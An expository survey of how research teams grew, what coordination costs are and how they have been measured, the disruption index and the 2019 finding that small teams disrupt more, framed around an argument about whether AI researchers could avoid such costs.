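# Team size and coordination costs in research, and whether AI researchers could avoid them

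## How research came to be done in teams

Teams now do most scientific research. For much of the twentieth century the usual paper had one or two authors, whereas a medical paper today has about six. Researchers who study science have tracked this change by counting the authors listed on papers, because bibliographic databases record them for tens of millions of articles. Team size properly means the number of people who produce a piece of research, but these researchers usually have to use the number of listed authors instead.

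People who divide a project have to explain things to one another and then fit the parts back together. The time, effort or quality they lose in doing so is the project's coordination cost. Some writers on artificial intelligence believe that this cost is one of the things slowing science down, and that AI researchers would avoid it. Their argument depends on claims about human teams, so this section begins with how large those teams have become and why.

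### Growth up to the early 2020s

Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi made the best-known count of team research in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007). They used 19.9 million articles from the Web of Science, a large database of journal papers, and 2.1 million US patents. The articles went back to 1955 for science and engineering, 1956 for the social sciences and 1975 for the arts and humanities. They counted any paper with more than one listed author as a team's work. They also sorted the articles into 252 subfields, so that growth in a few big fields would not be mistaken for a general trend.

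Research teams became larger and more common in most fields. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, and mean team size grew in 170 of the 171 subfields. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.7 to 2.3 over a shorter period. The exception was the humanities, where single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

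Economics shifted towards teamwork even though it has hardly any laboratories. In *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2026) studied nearly 500,000 publications and working papers from 1886 onwards and found that more than 95% of economics publications before 1950 had a single author. Wuchty and colleagues found that teams wrote 9% of economics papers in the late 1950s and 52% in the late 1990s. In the 64 leading journals that Chen and colleagues examined, the share of solo papers kept falling, by about 1.1 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019.

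*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) analysed 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024 and found that author counts rose in all 23 fields. The average rose from 2.6 authors per paper to 4.6 in computer science and passed six in medicine, but stayed below three in mathematics. The last column of the table gives the study's averages for the whole period. These are only roughly comparable with the older figures in the other columns, because the two databases define fields differently.

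| Field | Late 1950s (Wuchty and colleagues) | 1996–2000 (same source) | 2000–2024 average (Cunningham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Biology | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Physics | 1.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Computer science | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Psychology | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Economics | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Philosophy | 1.05 (late 1970s) | 1.06 | 1.5 |

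Teams have grown much larger in some fields. Astronomers mostly published alone until about 1960, but by 2025 their papers averaged around ten authors, according to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026). A few enormous collaborations can raise such averages, so Cunningham and colleagues trimmed the longest author lists before averaging. ISI (2020), the institute behind the Web of Science, cites a 2015 paper on the Higgs boson with 5,153 authors. Very large teams are still unusual. Across six fields, papers with more than 20 authors made up 0.41% of the total in 2010–2014 and 0.97% in 2023–2025, according to *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026).

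### Since 2022

The trend away from solo papers has recently partly reversed. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, counted authors on arXiv, an open repository where scientists in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields post their papers. Solo papers fell from 20.6% of submissions in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 11.2% in 2025 and 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026. The share rose in all eight of the repository's subject areas. Alsudais also used older snapshots of the same records to check whether solo papers gain co-authors later, which would inflate the recent figures. Of the papers that had one author in April 2022, 99.88% still had one four years later.

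The most obvious possible explanation is AI that can write text and code, which spread quickly after the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Alsudais did not test that explanation. Matsui (2026) came closer in *Return of the solo author*, using a database of over 300 million works. The long decline of solo authorship slowed or reversed after late 2022 in 23 of 26 fields, and the rise in the average number of authors also flattened in most fields, though less uniformly. The change was generally strong in fields where co-authors tend to supply writing, programming or statistics, such as psychology and computer science. There was little change in chemistry and physics, which depend on laboratories and instruments. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing some co-authors, but the evidence is correlational. The end of pandemic-era publishing and a surge in easily produced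 machine-written papers may also have contributed.

How teams divide their work may also be changing. PLOS ONE, a journal that covers most of science, requires authors to state who did what. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) analyzed these statements for 117,211 multi-author papers published between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, fewer people took part in each task than expected from the earlier trend, and each person covered a narrower range of tasks. Teams also became slightly smaller. The changes were concentrated in newly formed teams.

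Bianchini and Coroama describe a team's choice with a small model. For each task the team picks the number of people, n, that maximises

f(n, C) − Γ(n, C),

where f is the output of the task, C stands for the capabilities that AI gives each person, and Γ (gamma) is the coordination cost. If AI can do part of what an extra colleague would have done, that colleague adds less to f, and the best n falls even when coordination is no cheaper or dearer than before. This matters for reading the recent data. A shrinking team is not by itself a sign that coordination had been expensive, since the colleague may simply have become less necessary.

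This has not undone the earlier growth, since solo papers are still a small minority and the trend changed only a few years ago. The arXiv data will also soon be harder to interpret, because since October 2026 the repository has allowed each submitter only two new papers a month. This limit restricts a lone author more than a team, whose members can take turns submitting.

### What an author count measures

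An author list is a poor record of who did the work. Adams, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Scientific Teams and Institutional Collaborations*, pointed out that it leaves out contributors such as research assistants and includes people whose authorship is honorary. Honorary authorship, also called gift authorship, might go to a head of department who did little of the work or a junior colleague who needs a publication. Author lists now also leave out work done by AI systems. When a lone researcher hands the programming to an AI system, the paper still has one author, and the list doesn't show the work that a second person might have done five years earlier.

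Cunningham and colleagues tried to gauge how common gift authorship is. They gave each author of a paper with n authors a credit of 1/n and added up each person's credits for the year. On this measure, the average author's output fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. They suspect the cause is gift authorship, which reduces the credit given to those who did the work. If one of four authors did nothing, the other three each get a quarter of the credit when they deserve a third. But this explanation assumes that better tools have cancelled out any increase in coordination costs. Without that assumption, rising coordination costs could also explain the decline.

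The decline may also have a more mundane cause. The credits on each paper add up to one, so the average credit per person is the number of papers divided by the number of different people who signed them. An increase in students and technicians who sign only one paper would lower that average even if no one worked less well. The decline is therefore compatible with a heavy coordination burden, but does not show that there is one.

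### Why teams grew

Specialisation is the explanation that fits the widest range of fields. As knowledge accumulates, one person can master a smaller fraction of it, so a project that draws on several specialties needs several people. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. It would apply in economics or mathematics as much as in biology.

Equipment is the other familiar explanation. A particle accelerator or a large clinical trial needs many people, and the cost of an instrument encourages people to share it. Equipment must explain part of the growth of teams in the laboratory sciences, but it cannot explain all of the growth in research teams, because they also spread through the social sciences, where big equipment is rare. Mathematics is an even clearer case, since Wuchty and colleagues found that the proportion of its papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%. They also checked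 whether teams grew simply because there were more scientists to work with. In science and engineering, doubling the number of researchers in a subfield was associated with only a 2% increase in average team size, enough to account for about 9% of the growth.

Cheaper communication may have helped teams grow. Adams and colleagues studied 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities and found that team size rose by about 50% between 1981 and 1999. Team size grew by 2.19% a year in the 1980s and 2.57% a year in the 1990s, and the distance between collaborators also grew faster in the 1990s. They inferred that the cost of collaboration had fallen, perhaps because of better telecommunications.

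The longer record for economics does not fit neatly with the idea that the telephone and e-mail made larger teams possible. Collaboration between universities should have gained most from them, but Chen and colleagues found that the proportion of multi-author papers with authors at different institutions fell from about 90% in 1950 to between 60% and 70% in 2000, and recovered only after that. The COVID-19 pandemic, which made meeting difficult and remote work normal, increased the shares of solo papers and of papers with four or more authors, and reduced the share with two or three. A change in coordination costs evidently does not push all researchers toward larger teams or all of them toward smaller ones.

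Looser rules about authorship could lengthen author lists without any growth in the teams themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think this is a real factor. They doubt that interdisciplinary work alone explains the increase, since author counts have climbed since 1990 even in single-discipline journals. Nobody seems to know how much of the growth comes from looser authorship rules, but it would be surprising if most of it did, because the rise extends to patents and to fields with very different authorship customs.

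### Team papers and citations

Despite the effort of coordination, teams produce better work than solo researchers by the usual measure, citations. In science and engineering, Wuchty and colleagues found that team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. The advantage also grew for teams of a fixed size. Two-author papers received 30% more citations than solo papers in the 1950s and 74% more in the 1990s. Self-citation explained little of the advantage, since removing it lowered the ratio by only 5–10%.

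In the 1950s, a solo author in science or social science was more likely than a team to write one of the most highly cited papers. By the end of the century, a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. Chen and colleagues found that in economics, the papers most likely to become highly cited had one author in the 1950s, two from the 1960s to the 1980s, three in the 1990s and 2000s, and at least four in the 2010s.

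The higher citation rate of team papers does not show that coordination costs are trivial. Able researchers attract more collaborators, as Adams and colleagues noted, so part of the advantage may come from the researchers' ability rather than from teamwork. The ratio also compares citations per paper. By 2000 the average science paper had 3.5 authors, and the average team paper must have had more, so with 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper, it had fewer citations per author. Citations per author are not quite a measure of efficiency either, because people in teams divide their time among several papers. Citation counts also do not distinguish between kinds of influence, since a paper that refines an established idea can collect as many citations as one that replaces it.

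### The argument about AI researchers

The argument about AI starts from that last distinction and uses a few terms that need defining. An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data; the models discussed here read and write text. A model's working memory, or context, is the text it can take into account at one time. Models read and write in tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and engineers use tokens to measure both the size of a context and the amount of work a model does. Copies are running instances of the same model, each with its own working memory unless stated otherwise. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code and search.

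The argument itself has four premises:

1. Research teams are growing.
2. Larger teams produce less disruptive work, meaning work after which later authors cite it without citing what it built on. This comes from an influential study of 2019.
3. Coordination costs are a cause of that difference.
4. AI researchers would not bear those costs, either because they are copies of one model or because they form a unified AI researcher, a single system in which all parts of the work draw on one shared memory and one set of goals.

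If all four claims hold, science has been increasingly held back by its dependence on teams, and a large AI workforce would avoid the problem. The growth of teams is the best supported of the four, though it may have stalled since 2022. The others are more open to doubt. If large teams produce less disruptive work because they take on different projects, or because funders give them safer ones, better coordination would not change that. Copies of one model start with the same training, but once they work on different parts of a problem, each has read and tried things the others have not.

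How much a laboratory could speed up research by adding thousands of AI researchers depends partly on whether they could avoid coordination costs. If a thousand people on a project lose half their effort to coordination (an invented figure), a thousand equally able AI researchers who lost nothing would get twice as much done. If the human losses grow with team size, that advantage would be greater for larger teams. But if most of the loss has another source, such as experiments that cannot start until earlier ones have finished, AI researchers would face it too, and the ten-thousandth might add very little.

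## What coordination costs are and how large they are in human groups

Nobody knows what share of their effort research teams lose to coordination, partly because writers use the term "coordination costs" for different things. Economists use it broadly. *A Review of Economic Perspectives on Collaboration in Science* (Furman and Gaule, 2013) includes the difficulty of communicating, differences between members' goals and the temptation to let colleagues do the work. Psychologists tend to call these "process losses". *Science Policy Research Report* (Cummings, 2018) does the same, and uses "coordination" for only one such loss, the difficulty of integrating different tasks.

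In the broad sense, coordination costs include any time, effort or quality lost through sharing a project. This sense suits the argument about AI researchers better, because they might escape some of these losses and not others. A loss counts as a coordination cost if a single worker with all the team's skills and as many working hours as the whole team would not suffer it. No human fits that description, though a unified AI researcher might come close.

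Teams also gain from dividing work, and this makes the costs hard to see. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Becker and Murphy wrote the output of each member of a team of n people as

B(n) − C(n),

where B is what a member can produce thanks to specialisation and C is the cost of coordination. Both rise with n. The best team size is the one at which an extra member would add as much to C as to B. Most studies of real teams observe only the difference between the two. If output per head stays level as teams grow, C might be negligible, or it might be large and growing just as fast as B.

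### Six kinds of cost

The six main kinds of coordination cost are communication, waiting for others, duplicated work, combining and checking the parts, conflicting interests, and caution in group decisions. All six could easily arise in one laboratory. Suppose its members want to know whether a compound protects nerve cells. A chemist makes the compound, a biologist grows the cells, a microscopist photographs them, a programmer writes software to count the survivors, and a statistician analyses the counts.

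Communication comes first because hardly anything else can happen without it. The programmer needs to know what a dying cell looks like, so the biologist has to explain, which takes time from both. Some of the knowledge is also lost, because the biologist has looked at thousands of cells and cannot put everything they have learned into words.

When a microscopist has nothing to photograph because a chemist is busy with another project, the wait is a coordination cost. Waiting three weeks for cells to grow is not, because a scientist working alone would have to wait just as long.

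People duplicate work when they don't know what their colleagues have done. Two students might each spend a month on the same useless antibody because the first never told the second that it had failed. Deliberately repeating an important experiment is different, because it shows whether the first result was reliable.

Even when everyone has done a good job, someone has to put the parts together and check them. The programmer may have measured cells in pixels while the statistician assumed micrometres. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software gave thruster force in imperial units and the navigators' software was written for metric ones. One person writing both programs could still have made the mistake, but would have had fewer assumptions to reconcile.

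Team members also have interests of their own. The biologist, who expects to be the third author of five, may give the project only one day a week. The microscopist and the programmer may both believe they deserve to be first author, and the microscopist may hold back the images until they settle the matter. Economists disagree about how much withheld effort matters in science. Furman and Gaule report that it is central to economic models of teams, although people who expect to work together again have a reputation to protect. Adams and colleagues left it out of their own model, arguing that shirkers in science are severely punished because the rewards go to whoever makes a discovery first. This argument is more plausible for a paper's lead author than for the tenth author out of twenty.

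The last kind of coordination cost is caution in group decisions. Suppose the biologist proposes an odd experiment that would probably fail but would be important if it worked. If each member has a veto and an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, five members will all agree about 33% of the time and ten members about 11% of the time. The real effect is probably weaker, because colleagues influence one another and many laboratory heads decide alone. Some experiments also deserve to be rejected, so the loss is only the good ones that a group turns down and one person would have tried.

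A team can often reduce one of these costs by accepting more of another. If the two students had met every week, they would have spent more time talking and less on the useless antibody.

### Pairs and hierarchies

The classic account of why communication gets harder in large groups comes from Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks counted the pairs of people who might need to talk. Each of n people has n − 1 possible partners, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

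n(n − 1)/2.

Five people form 10 pairs, 20 people form 190, and 100 people form 4,950. This growth is quadratic, so doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Cummings, who takes the same count from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, incorrectly calls the growth exponential.

How this would affect a team's output depends on how much time each pair needs. Suppose everybody works 40 hours a week and each pair spends one of those hours talking. In a team of n people, each member then has 40 − (n − 1) hours left, and the whole team has n(41 − n).

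| Team size | Pairs | Hours each member spends talking | Hours the whole team has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 180 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 310 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 420 |
| 30 | 435 | 29 | 330 |
| 40 | 780 | 39 | 40 |

With these invented numbers, each person who joins a team of more than about 20 reduces its total output. Brooks made a similar point in what is now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Part of his reasoning was that experienced members also have to stop to train newcomers.

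Few teams rely on separate conversations between every pair of members. Twenty people who meet for an hour spend 20 person-hours, whereas hour-long conversations between all 190 pairs would take 380. Larger organisations usually adopt a hierarchy, in which everyone except the person at the top reports to exactly one superior. A hierarchy of n people therefore has n − 1 links, or 19 for twenty people.

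A hierarchy reduces the number of links between people, but messages have to pass through more steps. In a laboratory of 21 people, there might be one head and four group leaders, each with four researchers. A message sent through official channels between researchers in different groups then takes four steps: up to the sender's leader, on to the head, down to the other leader and then to the recipient. If 10% of the detail is lost at each step, only about 66% arrives. The head also has to handle everything that passes between groups, and may delay everyone else.

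Most large projects use something in between. Four groups of five people have 46 links if everyone within a group talks to one another and the four group leaders do the same. *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes many large research projects as teams of teams. This structure has its own problems, because the component teams often pursue goals that do not quite match. An earlier Academies report suggested giving each site some tasks it could do semi-independently, to spare people constant electronic communication.

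A hierarchy may also make a laboratory's research less original. Formal organisation works best when the work is routine, but a major discovery can require scientists to change their goals or collaborators halfway through a project, as Cummings and Kiesler point out in *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science*. They ask at what size organised projects begin to sacrifice creative advances, but do not claim to know. Whether hierarchical teams do less original science is part of the wider dispute about small and large teams.

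Brooks's formula is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of conversations a team could need. The actual number depends on how well people have divided the work.

### Surveys of collaborating scientists

Two studies of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation come closest to observing coordination in science directly. The first, Cummings and Kiesler's *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, examined 62 projects from 1998 and 1999. Projects that involved more disciplines did not seem to coordinate any worse, and they reported as many good outcomes as the others. But projects whose lead scientists were spread across more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, although meeting in person helped somewhat.

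In a second, larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) recorded how the members of 491 projects coordinated, such as by dividing up responsibilities and sharing knowledge. They also recorded outcomes, including new knowledge, new tools and the training of students. Teams that coordinated more had better outcomes. Teams spread over more universities coordinated less and had fewer good outcomes. Using a statistical analysis, Cummings and Kiesler attributed these poorer outcomes to the lack of coordination.

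The cost in this study is coordination that did not take place, which makes it awkward to measure. Cummings treats fewer meetings and less sharing of knowledge in large teams as signs of higher coordination costs, but someone who only timed the meetings would conclude that large teams had lower costs. Both could be right, because a team can lose hours to coordination or its work can suffer from too little of it.

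These results are also only correlations. A project that is going badly for some other reason may stop holding meetings, and scientists may spread a project over several universities because it is unusually difficult. Cummings's own review grades both early surveys as weak evidence of cause and effect.

Adams and colleagues, whose figures for American universities showed collaborators working ever further apart, built a similar idea into their model of how scientists form teams. A research budget R has to cover the wages w of n team members plus a coordination cost F:

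R(D) = w(s)n + F(D),

where s is the members' skill and D is the distance between them. F rises with distance, and rises faster as the distance grows. The number of people has no effect on F at all, which is almost the opposite of Brooks's account. The National Science Foundation surveys suggest that this is not absurd. The number of separate places may matter more than the number of people, at least for teams of the size that the Foundation usually pays for.

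### Output per scientist

Studies based on publication records are much larger than the surveys and seem at first to contradict them. Cummings found that research up to 2018 split consistently by sample size. Studies of dozens or hundreds of teams mostly concluded that larger teams worked together less well. Those covering thousands or millions of teams concluded that larger teams produced more papers, patents and citations, and none found an overall negative effect.

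The two sets of findings are compatible. A team of 15 can coordinate badly, produce twice as much as a team of five and still produce less per person. The large studies also leave out many of the worst failures, because teams that never publish do not appear in publication databases. They may also miscount team size. Cummings gives the example of a project that loses and replaces members at several stages and ends up with five authors, although nine people worked on it.

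Output per person is the relevant measure for coordination costs. Bikard, Murray and Gans studied this in *Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work* (2015), using the publications of 661 scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over about 30 years. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they divided each paper equally among its authors. Scientists who collaborated more wrote papers that were cited more, but they produced fewer papers by this count.

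This looks like a cost of coordination, although it could partly reflect the choice of projects, since scientists may look for collaborators when the work is difficult, and difficult work takes longer. The lower count is also weak evidence of how much good science the collaborators did, because their papers were better by the usual measure.

Adams and colleagues found the opposite. They also divided papers and citations, but among universities, and found that both rose with team size, citations more than papers. However, they compared whole fields within universities, such as all the chemists at one institution, and a department with more money can afford both larger teams and more research. The MIT study follows individual scientists, so it is better evidence of what happens to a person who decides to collaborate. Adams and colleagues did find one sign of a coordination cost. At a given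 team size, universities that collaborated more with foreign institutions or other leading universities produced fewer papers, though these collaborations were associated with more citations in total.

The loss may depend on who is in the team. In *Group heterogeneity increases the risks of large group size* (2013), Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues found that an additional member contributed less when a team spanned more disciplines or universities. This agrees with the early surveys about universities but not about disciplines. Cummings later used such results to consider whether a funder with $1.5 million should pay for one team of 15 scientists or three teams of five. The large team has 105 possible pairs of members, and the three small ones have 30 in total. Cummings expects the large team to publish more if its members can work fairly independently, and the small teams to publish more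 if the work requires close integration. That is a reasonable guess, but it had not been tested, and the review found no randomised trials of team size in science. In 2025, the National Academies still described large and even medium-sized studies of science teams as scarce.

### A randomised experiment

The best experimental evidence therefore comes from outside science. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, recruited people online to map damage from a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team received the same 1,567 messages from Twitter and had an hour to find the ones that reported damage, work out where it had happened and enter it on a shared map. Teams could use chat rooms and shared documents, but nobody told them how to organise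 themselves. The task was completed by 258 people in 47 teams.

People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose the easier and less productive parts of the job. But people in larger teams collaborated more, and in the largest teams this gain outweighed the loss of effort, so they did better than an equal number of people working separately.

The pay rules gave people a reason to hold back. A team's hourly wage was $6 plus up to $9, in proportion to its performance relative to the best team's. A person working alone who did half as well as the best team would earn $10.50, and could raise that to $15 by doubling their output. In a team of 32 that did half as well as the best, a member who doubled their own contribution would raise the team's output by only about 3% and their own pay by about 14 cents. The actual loss of effort seems modest compared with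 this difference in incentives.

The comparison with separate workers favored teams, though. All the separate workers had the same messages, so they were bound to find many of the same washed-out bridges, while a team could avoid this duplication by looking at the shared map. Scientists who work independently seldom all tackle the same problem, so collaboration would save them less duplicated work. The task also lasted only an hour, needed no expertise and involved no authorship to dispute, and the experiment included only four teams of 32. The experiment shows that a group of 32 people can gain more from working together than it loses, but not that a research team of that size does.

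It can be hard to tell how large a team is. Thirty-two people signed up to map the real typhoon, but only 18 names appear in the record of the work. Some of the others may have helped in ways the record did not capture, and some probably did nothing.

### Two opposite results from open-source software

Open-source software projects offer a much longer record of people working together. Anyone can read their code, and their files record each change, or commit, and who made it. Two groups of researchers used such records and reached opposite conclusions.

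Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi found in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (2014) that output per developer rises as more developers become active. In the typical project, total output grew as the number of active developers raised to the power of 4/3. Doubling the number of developers therefore multiplied total output by about 2.5 and raised output per developer by roughly 26%. The relationship held for groups of five to a few hundred, though the exponent varied between projects from just below 1 to 3. The effect tended to be weaker in large groups.

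In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) examined 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits by over 30,000 developers and found that output per person falls as teams grow. The title refers to Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too.

The two groups measured both output and team size differently. To measure output, Sornette and colleagues counted commits, while Scholtes and colleagues measured how much text each commit changed. Developers in a large project might make smaller commits to avoid interfering with one another, which would raise the number of commits even if they wrote no more code.

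The definition of team size probably matters more. Sornette and colleagues counted the developers who were active during a short period. In a project with 20 permanent members, five might make one commit each in a quiet week, and all 20 might make four each in the week before a release. Active developers would rise from five to 20 and commits from five to 80, so output would appear to grow as the square of team size. But the team would have the same 20 members in both weeks, and the increase would come from the deadline, which brought more of them to work and made each of them work harder.

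Scholtes and colleagues instead counted everyone who had contributed over roughly ten months. This avoids the problem of the busy week but includes many people who contributed very little. If ten regular developers each write 100 lines a week, and 90 occasional contributors join and average one line each, output per head falls from 100 lines to about 11, even though nobody has become less productive.

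Neither result is therefore a clean measure of coordination costs. The second is somewhat more informative because Scholtes and colleagues also looked at who edited the same files. They found that the fall in output per head was probably related to how quickly these overlaps multiplied as the team grew, as one would expect if developers were losing time accounting for one another's changes. This supports Brooks's idea, except that the pairs who matter are those whose work overlaps.

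### The cost of unclear credit

Scientists' careers depend on their reputations, so sharing credit for a discovery can hurt them even when the work itself goes smoothly. Furman and Gaule describe two ways this happens. Each author's credit usually shrinks as the number of authors grows. Readers also tend to attribute joint work to the most famous author, which sociologists call the Matthew effect, so a junior scientist who did half the work may receive much less than half the credit.

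Bikard, Murray and Gans used the choices of the MIT scientists to estimate how credit is shared. The scientists kept collaborating even though it lowered their output on the divided count, which suggests that two coauthors each get more than half the credit a sole author would. If so, scientists have an incentive to form teams even when they would produce more separately. But a scientist who expects a senior colleague to get all the attention may avoid a collaboration that would have been good for the research.

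Jones (2021), in *The Rise of Research Teams*, treats the loss of information about what each person contributed as one of the main costs of teamwork. Universities have to decide whom to hire and promote, but a joint paper does not show them who had the ideas. A wrong choice harms the person who misses a promotion, and it may also harm later research by putting less able people in charge of it.

There is evidence that such mistakes happen. In *Recognition for Group Work* (2017), Sarsons studied the careers of economists at leading American universities. Solo papers improved men's and women's chances of getting tenure, a permanent post, by about the same amount. Coauthored papers helped men almost as much as solo papers did but helped women considerably less. The simplest explanation is that when committees could not see who had done the work, they tended to credit the men.

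Individual contributions are easier to estimate when people change collaborators. In *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019), Ahmadpoor and Jones followed people across teams, using data on 24 million articles and 3.9 million patents. They estimated a score for each person based on how many citations that person's work tended to attract. The citation impact of a team's papers was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' scores, which is closer to the lower score than the ordinary average is. For two scientists who score 10 and 40, the harmonic average is 16 and the ordinary average is 25. Teams still did better than people working alone, but by less when their members' scores were further apart. One possible reason is that the stronger scientist loses time explaining and checking. Another is that strong scientists save their best ideas for equally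 strong colleagues.

### Which kinds researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest for conflicting interests. The mapping experiment shows that people withhold effort in a team, and the tenure decisions show that unclear credit changes careers, but neither measures how much research is lost as a result. The evidence is next strongest for communication and integration. The National Science Foundation surveys recorded how much teams did to coordinate, and the open-source study recorded how often developers worked on the same files. These suggest a cost, but nobody recorded how many hours the teams lost.

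The other three kinds of coordination cost are mainly inferred. Waiting and duplicated work must happen in laboratories, but these studies do not measure how much. Caution in group decisions has the least support, because none of these studies compared the experiments that a team rejected with those its members would have tried alone.

The net effect of team size on output is also uncertain. Output per head fell among the MIT scientists and in one of the open-source studies, but rose in the other open-source study and in the comparison of university departments. This research provides no basis for a figure such as "teams lose 30% of their effort to coordination". Output per head seems more likely than not to fall when people's work overlaps heavily or when they are spread across many institutions. A large team may lose very little when people can work fairly independently.

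## How disruption is measured, and the 2019 finding that small teams disrupt more

Coordination might change the kind of research teams do as well as the amount, for instance by making them more cautious. The best-known evidence that large teams do a different kind of research is based on a score called the disruption index.

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) devised the index for patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*. They reasoned that if an invention makes the technologies it builds on obsolete, later inventors will cite it without citing them, but if it improves those technologies, later inventors will cite both. They called the first kind of invention "destabilizing" and the second "consolidating". Writers on team size usually call them "disruptive" and "developmental".

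### How the index works

To score a paper, researchers look up every later paper that cites either the paper itself or any of the works in its reference list. They then count three groups:

- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

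The disruption index is

DI = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 60 cite only its references. The score is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10 + 60) = 0.2. Swapping the 30 and the 10 would make it −0.2. A paper scores 1 if every later paper in the count cites it and none of its references, and −1 if every one cites it along with at least one of its references.

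The papers in R pull the score towards zero. If 960 later papers cited only the references, instead of 60, the score in the example would drop from 0.2 to 0.02. This is partly reasonable, because a paper has hardly replaced its predecessors if hundreds of researchers still cite them and not it. But it also makes the score depend on which works the paper cites. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (*Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, 2026) point out that a single very famous reference can severely lower a paper's score.

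Two patents that Funk and Owen-Smith examined illustrate high and low scores. Columbia University's patent on a way of inserting foreign genes into cells was one of the foundations of biotechnology. By 2010, 339 later patents had cited it, and only one of those also cited a technology that Columbia's patent built on. Another 14 cited only the older technologies. The score is therefore (338 − 1)/(338 + 1 + 14), or 0.95. Monsanto's patent on a soybean that resists the company's own weedkiller scored −0.85. All 150 of the later patents that cited it also cited something it built on. The new bean made those older patents more valuable, and by then Monsanto had bought the firms behind nearly all of them.

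Scores change as citations accumulate. The patent on PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, scored 0.16 after five years and 0.37 by 2010.

### Citations, importance and novelty

The disruption index measures something different from the number of citations. Among 2.9 million patents, Funk and Owen-Smith found a correlation of only 0.03 between the two. Wu, Wang and Evans's 2019 study, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, illustrates the difference with two physics papers that had received similar numbers of citations. One, from 1987, proposed that some systems drift by themselves into a state where a small disturbance can set off a large avalanche. Most later authors cited it without also citing its references, and it scored 0.86. The other, from 1995, reported a Bose–Einstein condensate of sodium atoms, a state in which very cold atoms behave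 as one. Later authors nearly always cited it together with the work of Bose, Einstein and other predecessors, and it scored −0.58.

The sodium experiment earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, but it built closely on earlier work. As Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) explain in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, another group had already made a condensate from rubidium, and the sodium one was more than a hundred times larger. They also scored 511 papers that won Nobel Prizes and found that 21% were developmental. The prizewinners were more than ten times as likely as ordinary papers to be highly disruptive, but also three to six times as likely to be strongly developmental.

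A paper is novel if it contains something new when it appears, but its disruption score depends on how later papers cite it, so an original idea that nobody takes up is novel without being disruptive. Wu and colleagues measured novelty by checking whether a paper's references came from journals that authors rarely cite together. On this measure, novelty rose slowly with team size up to about ten authors, while disruption fell. In larger teams, novelty fell sharply, to below the level of solo authors.

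Tests of whether the index agrees with scientists' judgments of which papers are disruptive have had mixed results. Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their fields. The papers named as disruptive had an average score of 0.215, in the top 2% of all papers, and those named as developmental averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. This is encouraging, but the scholars had first seen the two physics papers as examples, and the papers that came to mind most easily were probably the clearest cases.

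Leibel and colleagues had less success with a survey in which researchers judged their own papers. The researchers considered work groundbreaking when it was both novel and important, but their judgements did not match the disruption scores. The index may be flawed, researchers may misjudge their own work, or most groundbreaking work may not be disruptive. On the last possibility, Leibel and colleagues cite an analysis of 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, in which only 11% challenged the existing literature. The index is safest to read literally, as a record of whether later authors kept citing a paper's predecessors.

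### The data behind the 2019 finding

Wu and colleagues collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects dating from 1954 to 2014. The papers came from the Web of Science and the software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They could score fewer than half of these works, partly because many papers had no citations and the patent records did not separate applicants' citations from examiners' until after 2001.

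| | Collected | Scored | Period of scored works | Fall in disruption from 1 to 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 42 million | 24.2 million | 1954–2014 | 70 percentile points |
| Patents | 5 million | 2.5 million | 2002–2014 | 30 percentile points |
| Software projects | 16 million | 26,900 | 2011–2014 | 50 percentile points |

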